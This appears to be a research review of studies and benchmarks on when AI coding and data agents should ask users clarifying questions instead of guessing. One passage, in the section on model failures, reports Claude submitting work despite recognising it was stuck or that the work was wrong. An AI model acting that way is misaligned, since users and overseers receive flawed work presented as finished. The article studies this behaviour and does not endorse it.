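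Compared with strong prompting and other uncertainty-based methods, SAGE-Agent achieved 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. An agent could also raise its coverage by asking about everything, so the combination of higher coverage and fewer questions is some evidence for aiming the computation at the missing information. The design also separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model will predict. This distinction matters because the user is the wrong person to ask about, for example, how to write a database query. However, the approach suits gaps that correspond to a parameter, and a vague goal such as "report on the pit stops" may not map to one.

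Both measures can also serve as training rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model for how far an exchange with the user shifts its beliefs towards the user's actual goal. Without such a signal, according to the paper, models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little.

### One agent to find the gap and another to write the code

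A coding agent working in a large repository cannot easily list every program the user might want, so several researchers have changed the harness instead. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The main agent explores the repository and edits the code, while an intent agent reads the record of its actions and looks for signs that something essential is missing. The work is split because an agent that is fixing a bug may not check whether it has understood the request.

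They tested the design on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues that Ambig-SWE also starts from. Each issue comes with tests that a correct fix must pass. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The most useful comparison is with a single agent that had the same access to the user and a prompt at every turn to check for gaps and ask about them. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's Codex coding tool, gives these results from the revised paper:

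| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions allowed | 54.8% | – |
| Shortened issue, one agent checks and codes | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened issue, separate intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Original issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

On these figures, removing the information lowered Claude's score by 15.6 points. The single agent recovered 41% of that loss and the two agents recovered 94%. The 70.4% figure is somewhat uncertain because Science to Startup's summary of *Ask or Assume?* attributes it to an agent that was told the issue was incomplete and had to ask before starting. The paper's abstract, however, describes the two-agent system as closing the gap with agents that have fully specified instructions, which fits the table. The two-agent system's 8.2-point advantage over the single agent holds under either account.

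The whole gain came from tasks on which Claude asked questions. With the intent agent, it asked on 344 of the 500 tasks (68.8%), averaging about three questions on each. Subtraction from the published percentages gives 227 of these solved, compared with 153 for the agent with no access to the user. Claude could usually solve the other 156 tasks without help: it solved 120 of them, and the agent with no access to the user solved 121.

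Kimi K2.6 reached the same overall score as Claude by asking nearly three times as many questions. It questioned the user on 87% of tasks and asked an average of 8.7 questions. The two models would score differently if the metric counted the user's time.

The single agent was also instructed to look for gaps, so that instruction alone doesn't explain the 8.2 points. Some of them may come from the extra computation of having a second agent read the record, rather than from dividing the work. The difference in gains also depends on how both arrangements do on the original issues. That difference would be −8.2 points if the intent agent had no effect on those issues.

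*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing the work between two agents may not be what helps. In this study, a small model was trained to ask questions while a separate, unchanged model drafted the answer. On problems that require chains of facts, the trained questioner found 89.5% of the necessary evidence, while the same model with only a prompt found 78.3% after an equal number of questions. When the trained model also did the drafting, it lost only about two points, so the gain came from training it to ask well rather than from using a separate agent. However, the questions in this test were searches of a document collection, and the models in *Ask or Assume?* had no such training, so a separate agent might still help a model that hasn't learned to ask.

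### Keeping a record of what is unknown

In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) give a single agent a form to fill in. At the start of a conversation, this schema-guided agent decides what kind of problem the user has and lists the details it will need. For a bug, these might be the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce it. The agent marks the details it doesn't yet have as unknown and asks the user about them until it has enough to begin. It keeps updating the form while it explores and edits the code.

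King and Flanigan's benchmark turns the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified into conversations. The agent begins with a short message based on the issue's title, without the details that would let the agent skip the conversation. A simulated user, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, has the full text of the issue but cannot see the solution or the tests. It revises any reply in which it claims to have done something it can't do, such as run the code. They compared their agent with plain OpenHands and with the interactive agent from Ambig-SWE. All three had the same tools, including one for messaging the user.

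| Model | OpenHands | Ambig-SWE's interactive agent | Schema-guided agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Average | 32.9% | 44.1% | 46.9% |

The schema-guided agent solved more tasks than plain OpenHands with every model and used less computation, averaging 51 steps and $0.38 per task against 61 steps and $0.48. The extra computation in OpenHands did not make up for the missing information about what the user wanted.

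The form itself accounts for only 2.8 points of the 14-point average improvement over OpenHands. The existing interactive agent already provides the other 11.2 points, and with Devstral it does better than the form.

GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-mini also disappears. In plain OpenHands, GPT-5 solved 13 percentage points more of the tasks, but with the form it solved slightly fewer. King and Flanigan trace some of GPT-5's failures to the conversation, where it asked unnecessary questions or did not follow up on a missing detail. They used a language model to label which messages sought information, and its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. For each model, the agent that sought information most often also solved the most tasks. This is a correlation across only 12 combinations of model and agent, and the agents differed in other ways. But it explains how GPT-5 in plain OpenHands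 could exchange about 12 messages per task with the user and still come last of the three GPT-5 agents, since messages that report progress or offer further help don't provide anything the agent needs.

### Whether the design gives the gap away

The main objection to these results is that each design gives the agent a signal that something may be missing. An agent using active task disambiguation asks questions without first deciding whether any are necessary. The schema-guided agent has to fill in a form with spaces for unknown details, and every conversation in its benchmark starts with details missing. The intent agent only looks for gaps. Ordinary user requests come with no such signal, and noticing that something is missing may then be the hardest part. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that models had difficulty telling underspecified issues from complete ones, even though interaction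 improved performance on the underspecified ones by up to 74%. King and Flanigan cite a study of real coding sessions in which agents sought clarification only 1–2% of the time.

The hint's contribution varies. On Dialogue-SWEBench, the interactive agent accounts for 80% of the improvement over plain OpenHands. In *Ask or Assume?*, allowing questions and telling a single agent to check for gaps accounts for 44% of the improvement over an agent that cannot ask, and the intent agent accounts for the rest. The timing of the questions also suggests that the intent agent does more than respond to a reminder. With an intent agent, Claude asked 43.4% of its questions in the middle of the work, after it had seen some of the code. The single agent was reminded at every turn but asked 43.9% of its questions late, after it had committed to an approach. An agent that was told the issue was incomplete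 and required to ask before it began asked 97.6% of its questions at the start.

Defenders of the approach can also reply that a general reminder is a legitimate part of the method, so an experiment may include one if it will also be used in deployment. A developer can add "check whether anything essential is missing" to every request, or run an intent agent every time, without knowing what any particular user has left out, whereas adding "this request is incomplete" would require reading the request first. Scale AI takes a similar position in its account of HiL-Dynamics, describing the decision to ask for help as a capability of "the entire agentic system" and not of the model alone.

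That reply works only if the reminder does little harm when nothing is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 requests have an essential gap, and that an agent with a reminder asks about nine of them. If it also asks about 30% of the complete requests, that adds 27 needless questions, so three out of four of its questions would waste the user's time. The 156 tasks on which Claude asked no questions are encouraging, but Edwards and Schuster tested it on underspecified versions of the issues, so their results don't measure how often the agent would question a user who had already explained everything. Measuring that requires a test that mixes complete and incomplete requests without telling the agent which is which.

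## The case that models can ask but have not been trained to

An agent with a question tool and plenty of compute may still guess instead of asking. The third view is that it guesses because developers trained it on tasks that never rewarded asking. In *HiL-Bench*, Scale AI's announcement of its benchmark, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call this shortfall "a training problem, not a capability problem".

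In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. Suppose developers reward the pit-stop agent for each correct count. If every training request states the threshold, asking a question cannot raise the reward. If some requests leave out the threshold but nobody is available to answer, guessing among the 20 thresholds still earns the reward 5% of the time, while stopping to ask earns nothing. In both cases the agent learns to pick a number and finish. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticise most existing benchmarks for scoring a lucky guess as highly as a question.

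If this account is right, we would expect agents to neglect a tool for asking questions even when their instructions mention it, and to use extra compute mostly to finish the wrong task. Training on tasks where asking questions improves the result should change this behavior, even if the harness stays the same.

### Three hundred tasks with gaps

HiL-Bench contains 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of issues from large codebases, and 150 database questions from BIRD, a test of turning questions into SQL queries. Each task has three to five gaps, which Trinh and colleagues call blockers. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. Each blocker must be realistic, have one exact resolution and be impossible to look up or guess. The answer to one blocker must not reveal the answer to another.

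Most blockers become apparent only once the agent starts work. A request to filter schools by "overall" rating looks complete until the agent opens the table and finds seven similar rating columns. To check that the tasks require exploration, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the question tool but no access to the databases. Its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore.

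The tool, `ask_human`, passes each question to Llama 3.3 70B, which compares it with the task's list of blockers. A question can get at most one answer, so an agent cannot resolve several blockers with one long message. The agent's instructions mention a knowledgeable human and tell it to ask when it cannot resolve something from the environment.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. If the agent asks *Q* questions, of which *Q_rel* are relevant, and these cover *B_found* of the task's *B* blockers, then

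$$P=\frac{Q_{rel}}{Q},\qquad R=\frac{B_{found}}{B},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

| Tasks | Model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, with `ask_human` | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
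|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
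| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on SQL and from 69.1% to 9.4% on software. GPT-5.3-Codex best fits the explanation that models can ask useful questions but have not been trained to. The SQL tasks had about four blockers each, and it asked an average of one question per task, but more than half of its questions addressed a blocker. Gemini fits less well, because it asked 6.6 questions per SQL task and wasted nearly two thirds of them.

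The drop is large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and required at least one model to score close to 90% when given all the answers. These rules guarantee a wide gap between scores with the information and scores with neither the information nor anyone to ask. They don't determine how much of the drop an agent recovers once it can ask, so the recovery is more informative than the drop. The rules also exclude every missing detail that models usually fill in correctly by default, so the scores don't measure how often agents fail on ordinary incomplete requests.

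### How missed blockers compound

To pass a HiL-Bench task, an agent needs the answer to every blocker. If it finds each of *n* blockers independently with probability *r*, it finds them all with probability *r*ⁿ. With the benchmark's average of 3.8 blockers per task, an agent that finds 90% of them would get all the answers on 67% of tasks, one that finds 80% on 43%, and one that finds 50% on 7%.

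The table's scores are pass@3, so the comparison needs one more step. If the attempts are also independent and the agent always succeeds once it has every answer, then

$$\text{pass@3}=1-(1-r^n)^3$$

Using the recall of each model, with *n* = 3.99 for SQL and 3.55 for software, the formula gives these predictions:

| Tasks | Model | All blockers found in one attempt | Predicted pass@3 | Measured pass@3 |
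|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.04% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 17.3% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.3% | 32.7% | 35.3% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 9.4% |

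Six of the eight predictions are within three points of the measured score. The formula fails for the GPT models on SQL, most clearly for GPT-5.4, which passed about 20 times as many tasks as predicted, probably because the blockers it found were concentrated in certain tasks. If an agent finds every blocker in some tasks and none in the others, a recall of 22.7% is enough to pass 22.7% of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex may also have passed some tasks without asking any questions, since the selection rule allows a few such passes.

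The formula's close fit elsewhere is partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Clustering makes its predictions too low, while leaving out the mistakes that agents make after they have the answers makes them too high. For example, Claude failed about 31% of software tasks even with full information.

The program behind `ask_human` makes mistakes too. In a validation test it recognised 91% of the questions that human annotators had matched to a blocker. If the program's errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of 3.8 blockers, and doesn't rephrase those the program rejects, will get all the answers about 70% of the time.

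Compounding also hides progress by weak agents. Raising *r* from 20% to 30% increases the chance of finding everything from 0.2% to 1%, whereas raising it from 80% to 90% increases that chance from 43% to 67%. A method that made GPT-5.4 notice 50% more blockers could therefore barely change its pass@3. Recall is the better measure of whether longer reasoning or a new harness makes such an agent ask.

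### Different failures in different models

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. On SQL tasks, at least three quarters of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs that the agent then applied consistently. For example, when asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 ignored the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Giving the agent the question tool barely changed this pattern, because the agent rarely noticed anything to ask about.

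Claude more often recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues highlight that this happened in 45% of its "alignment failures", in which it pursued the wrong goal or submitted work despite evidence that the work was wrong. The 45% is nine of 20 SQL runs, all without a question tool. With the tool, it was eight of 20, which is better evidence that Claude fails to act on its doubts, though still only a few runs.

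Gemini often explored without making the decisive tool call. On SQL, this accounted for 56% of its tool-use failures without `ask_human` and 18% with it. Most of the remaining failures were calls with the wrong parameters.

So training models to "ask more" would not suit all three families. The GPT models would have to detect more blockers, Claude would have to act on its uncertainty, and Gemini would have to ask narrower questions. These comparisons also can't show what caused these behaviors, because they cover only finished models. Testing whether training is the cause requires changing a model's training.

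### Rewarding a model for its questions

Trinh and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask about blockers. They trained one on 120 SQL tasks and the other on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks from each domain. The harness and tools stayed the same. During training, the model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it received an additional reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

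On a task with four blockers, a model that finds three of them with four questions earns a reward of 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.55. A model that asks nothing earns zero. Each new blocker found adds 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent solves the task.

Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on software. Precision and recall improved in both domains, and so did pass@3, even though training did not reward passing. The version trained on SQL also improved on software tasks, and the version trained on software improved on SQL, though both gains were smaller than those from training in the same domain. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve alone.

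The experiment is good evidence that training can make models better at asking questions. Some of what transferred between domains, though, could be skill at phrasing questions that the answering program accepts, because both domains use the same tool, the same program and tasks built by the same team. With 30 test tasks, each task accounts for 3.3 points of pass@3. Every training task had at least three blockers, so the model never practised proceeding without questions when a request was complete.

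### Learning when not to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions, some of them from PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for a company's operating loss when the table lists two years. The model could question a simulated user who knew the intended year.

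When a prompt let the model choose whether to ask for clarification, it judged poorly, asking on roughly 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, made its answers more accurate, but afterwards it never asked, even though the examples were conversations with clarification requests.

Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with two extra rewards. The first adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. The second measures how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward grows with the logarithm of the ratio. This second reward is related to the expected information gain of active task disambiguation,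 but it is available only during training because it uses the actual reply and the known answer.

After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.795, compared with 0.481 for the prompted version. This is a large improvement in judgement, but because only 16% of the PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, about 60% of the trained model's clarification requests would still concern clear questions.

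### Whether rewarding success alone causes the habit

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) more directly test the claim that rewarding only success discourages asking. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, to find the functions in a codebase that a fix should change. The agent could question simulated users, and 12 of every 13 training prompts were deliberately vague. They rewarded one version only for getting the task right. For another, they added rewards and penalties based on how much effort its questions demanded and whether it respected the user's preferences about interaction.

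| Version, on vague prompts | Task score | Sessions with low user effort |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Reward for success only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Reward for success and good interaction | 56.3 | 75.6% |

Giving the untrained model access to the user brought no improvement, which supports the view that a question tool alone is not enough. Rewarding only task success raised the task score as much as the fuller reward did, but it didn't improve the user's experience, because the agent learned to ask questions that the user couldn't answer or had to research.

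This suggests that rewarding success teaches an agent to guess only when the training tasks are fully specified or give it nobody to ask. If a question can supply a missing fact, the same reward gives the agent a reason to ask it, but no reason to spare the user's time.

With the full reward, the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked at least one question rose from 50% to 100%, and it still rarely asked on precise ones. Some of the improvement carried over to complete software repairs, which it had not been trained on. Its success rate there rose from 29% to about 36% on vague prompts and fell from 55.8% to about 53% on precise ones, so the gap between the two narrowed by about 10 points. The vague test had 100 tasks, so the seven-point rise is about seven tasks.

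Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents. The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines, and participants rated it 3.75, against 3.45 for the untrained version. However, it resolved only 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the untrained version. Some participants complained of excessive or generic questions. GPT-5 resolved 85%, though participants often faulted it for asking too few questions.

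*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with people, and it had clearer results on an easier kind of task. The researchers hid some of the details in descriptions of images and rewarded Qwen3-8B for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. In 456 sessions with 76 participants, the trained assistant helped people match reference images better while asking fewer questions and taking less time. The improvement came from better interaction rather than better guesses. However, anyone can easily describe colours and objects, while a person reporting a software bug may not know the detail that the agent needs.

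### Good questions without special training

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used one model, CLARITI, to write the questions and an unchanged coding agent to use the answers. CLARITI is a version of Qwen3-8B. Its reward favoured questions that the user could answer, that did not repeat the issue or one another, and that sought the kinds of information most closely linked to success, especially error messages. The test used 250 software issues with details removed.

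| Who writes the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, original issue | 41.6% | – |

After reinforcement learning, a small model that had asked unhelpful questions matched GPT-5 while asking two fewer questions per issue. When training left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, little better than asking nothing. *SpeakRL* (2025) similarly found that rewarding only the quality of a model's questions improved task completion.

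The GPT-5 result matters more for the third view. With a prompt and no special training, GPT-5 recovered 69% of the performance lost to the missing details, and CLARITI beat it by three issues. This supports the claim that models can ask, since a strong model wrote useful questions when the procedure required it to. But it also suggests that when a request is known to be incomplete, a harness that forces the model to ask can make up for much of its failure to ask unprompted.

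Forcing an agent to ask questions does not always help, and it can add work without getting the agent anything it needs. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question raised the share of runs with a question from 38% to 100%, but average task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference within the margin of error. The agent also took about 38 steps per task, up from 28.

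The strongest evidence against the need for training comes from *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which improved agents' communication by rewriting only the prompt. A model reads the records of earlier runs and proposes edits, and an edited prompt becomes the new best only if it raises success on separate validation tasks. The agents could ask in plain text or send the user a form.

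The revised prompts scored highest in eight of nine settings and tied for highest in the ninth. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on software tasks, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.214. The same model scored 0.387 with full information, so the revised prompt closed about 30% of the gap. On customer-service tasks, the revised prompts beat the best alternative by at most 0.025.

This is also learning by trial and error, but the lessons are stored in the prompt, which is part of the harness, and the model's weights don't change, so it weakens the claim that scaffolding cannot be a main remedy. It also shows that reluctance to ask is only part of the problem. When restricted to plain text, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked at least one question on every software task and still scored only 0.135.

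### Newer models

On the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain, scores had risen sharply by 5 December 2026. Muse Wonder 1.0 led with a pass@3 of 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3%, whereas the paper had reported 24% for it on the two domains combined. The leaderboard doesn't explain the difference, so its scores are safe to compare only with each other. The best of them are far above the roughly 30% ceiling that HiL-Dynamics reported.

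These models may still be unreliable, because a pass@3 of 79.7% is compatible with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 27% to 80%. If attempts and blockers were independent, as in the compounding calculation, the leading model would find about 79% of blockers and solve 41% of tasks on its first try.

All of these models ran in SWE-agent, so a change of harness cannot explain the rise. But reasoning-effort settings differ between entries, and newer models may be better at the underlying tasks. The scores don't climb steadily with each release. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Opus 4.7 at 41.7%, although their margins of error overlap. MiniMax's score jumped from 38.3% with M3 to 65.7% with M3.1 Flash. One would expect jumps of that size between neighbouring versions if some developers had begun training their models to ask, but they could also reflect training on HiL-Bench itself,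 since 200 of its 300 tasks are public.

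## Whether the agent can recover the missing information without asking

Whether an agent has to ask depends on where the missing information is. A column description might define "quick", or only the user might know the threshold. Supporters of the three views disagree partly because they have different gaps in mind. Pu et al. and Huang et al. label gaps by what the agent lacks, not by where it could find it, so their labels don't show whether the agent has to ask. LHAW therefore adds a second classification, based on what happens when agents attempt the incomplete task.

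### How LHAW removes a detail and tests the result

LHAW, which Scale AI released in February 2026, turns complete tasks into incomplete ones. A language model first splits the request into small pieces of information and gives each two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go with a wrong value, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the right one. The product

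$$\text{priority}=\text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability})$$

ranks the pieces for removal. The required name of an output file has a priority of 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nothing else reveals the right one. An equally critical input file has a priority of 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder.

The model then rewrites the request without one or two of these pieces. For example, one office task specifies a particular sky blue for spreadsheet headers, and the rewritten request keeps the instruction to change the colour but omits the new colour. Pu and colleagues also tried vague wording ("a specific shade of blue"), which hurt performance more than deletion did. Gemini 3 Flash solved 19% of the vaguely worded office tasks within three attempts, compared with 30% after deletion. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases encourage confident wrong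 assumptions, while an omission can alert the agent that something is missing. The released benchmark uses only deletion, so it may understate how much ordinary vague requests hurt performance.

Finally, agents attempt each variant several times, and LHAW compares which checkpoints each run passed.

| Class | Result of the runs | How this could happen with the pit stops |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | The user made up the threshold |
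| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, but the runs end differently | An old report defines "quick", and only some runs open it |
| Benign | Every run succeeds | The column description defines "quick" |

Deleting a detail sometimes leaves a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 turns it into a request for all users. An agent can fulfil that request perfectly and still fail the original test. LHAW discards such variants when every run reaches the same result and a judge model agrees that the result satisfies the new wording.

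The classes depend on the agent and on a small number of runs. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail three runs in a row about half the time, so "outcome-critical" doesn't always mean that the agent can't recover the missing information.

### Results on three benchmarks

The benchmark's 285 variants come from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many connected tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro. Pu and colleagues kept tasks on which strong models did reasonably well with full information. In one condition, agents also had an `ask_user` tool connected to a simulated user who knew the removed details. The prompt introducing the tool warned that the task might be missing critical information.

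| Benchmark | Model | Full information | With gaps | With gaps and `ask_user` | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
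| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

The scores are pass@3. On MCP-Atlas, Opus lost 53 points when details were missing and recovered 31 of them by asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet lost only 17 points and recovered none. The size of these losses partly reflects the mix that Pu and colleagues chose, since half of the MCP-Atlas variants are outcome-critical, compared with 31 of the 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. The results by class are more informative. These are the averages of all five models tested on MCP-Atlas:

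| Class | Full information | With gaps | With gaps and `ask_user` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 variants) | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent (30) | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign (20) | 97% | 94% | 94% |

When an agent has nobody to ask, *a* = 0 and the formula *U* = *F*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*] simplifies to *U* = *Fg*. Dividing the second column by the first therefore estimates *g*, the chance that the agent finds or guesses the missing information. Over three attempts, that chance is about 11% for outcome-critical gaps, 68% for divergent ones and 97% for benign ones.

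The low score without asking on outcome-critical gaps partly reflects how LHAW defined that class, since it put variants there when runs failed. The rise to 63% is better evidence for the first view, because an answer from the user worked where repeated attempts failed. In an especially clear example, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) removed the rule for assigning results to boxes in a simulated science task. The rule was arbitrary, so the agent could learn it only by asking. In failures the researchers inspected, agents chose a box without asking.

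Divergent gaps fit the second view better, because some runs find or guess the missing detail, and more thorough exploration could make this happen more often. However, pass@3 understates the value of asking about these gaps, because it counts a variant as solved even if two of the three runs fail. For benign gaps, there is little for any of the three views to explain, and asking mostly takes up the user's time. GPT-5.2 solved two fewer benign variants when it had the tool.

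Sonnet had nothing to learn by asking on most of the SWE-Bench Pro variants. It solved 65 of the 69 divergent or benign variants without asking. On the 31 outcome-critical variants, it solved 14 without the tool for asking and 15 with it, while GPT-5.2 went from none to 22. Sonnet therefore gained so little on these largely because it asked in only 11% of runs, which supports the third view. It asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas, so it was able to use the tool.

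GPT-5.2's rise is probably somewhat inflated. It failed every outcome-critical variant on SWE-Bench Pro and solved every other one, which suggests that its own runs determined how the variants were classified. If so, it would probably have solved a few of the 31 in three fresh attempts without asking any questions.

The kind of detail that is missing is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether the agent can recover it. Sonnet solved 91% of the SWE-Bench Pro variants with a missing input, but only 35% of those on MCP-Atlas. This is probably because a codebase contains the files an issue refers to, as well as conventions and tests that narrow down what the code should do, whereas a set of connected tools may contain nothing that shows which record the user meant.

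Even in code, removing information that the agent could recover often lowers its success rate. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed one to three kinds of information from software issues, and Seed-OSS-36B's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 variants. An agent can often recover a missing error message by running the code, but this one had at most 30 steps, so allowing more steps might have reduced the loss.

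### Two missing details instead of one

On MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues compared variants that lacked one detail with variants that lacked two.

| Model | One missing | One missing, with `ask_user` | Two missing | Two missing, with `ask_user` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
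| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Agents that couldn't ask the user scored about 51% on average with one missing detail and 39% with two, while agents that could ask scored about 71% and 73%. This fits the first view, though the tasks with one missing detail differ from those with two and have a different mix of the three classes. The result differs from HiL-Bench, where scores stayed low even with a question tool because each task had several gaps. LHAW's simulated user can answer several questions in one message, and its agents know that something may be missing.

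The agents could also tell, to some extent, which missing details mattered. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet asked more often on outcome-critical variants than on benign ones. Across 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to help and 124 when it described a busy executive. With fewer questions, the gain in checkpoints passed fell from 26 points to 17. Asking did not fully restore most scores, and Pu and colleagues suggest that a missing detail can cause further failures once the agent has begun to act on a wrong assumption.

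### Requirements that emerge during the work

Some requirements become apparent only once the agent has opened a file or tested a first answer. *RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProgSpec, a set of 270 tasks in coding, mathematics and answering questions from documents. Annotators broke the tasks down into 1,551 requirements. The requests state 360 of them, and another 474 are implied by the request or by common knowledge, such as the rule that log(*x* − 1) needs *x* to be greater than 1. The other 717 are latent, meaning the agent has to examine evidence to establish them. For example, a test in the repository might show that empty input should return an empty result, which the request doesn't mention. The score is the share of requirements met, weighted 1 for stated, 2 for implied and 3 for latent ones.

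The agent can recover every requirement from the material supplied, so it never has to ask. Song and colleagues' harness, RepoMAS, borrows its method from open-source projects. It keeps a draft of the requirements and records each new one as an "issue" with the evidence attached. One model call proposes a revision, another checks it, and RepoMAS reruns only the steps that the revision affects. For a request to parse time intervals, RepoMAS found that the library's interval type stored only a start and an end, so it ruled repeating intervals out of scope.

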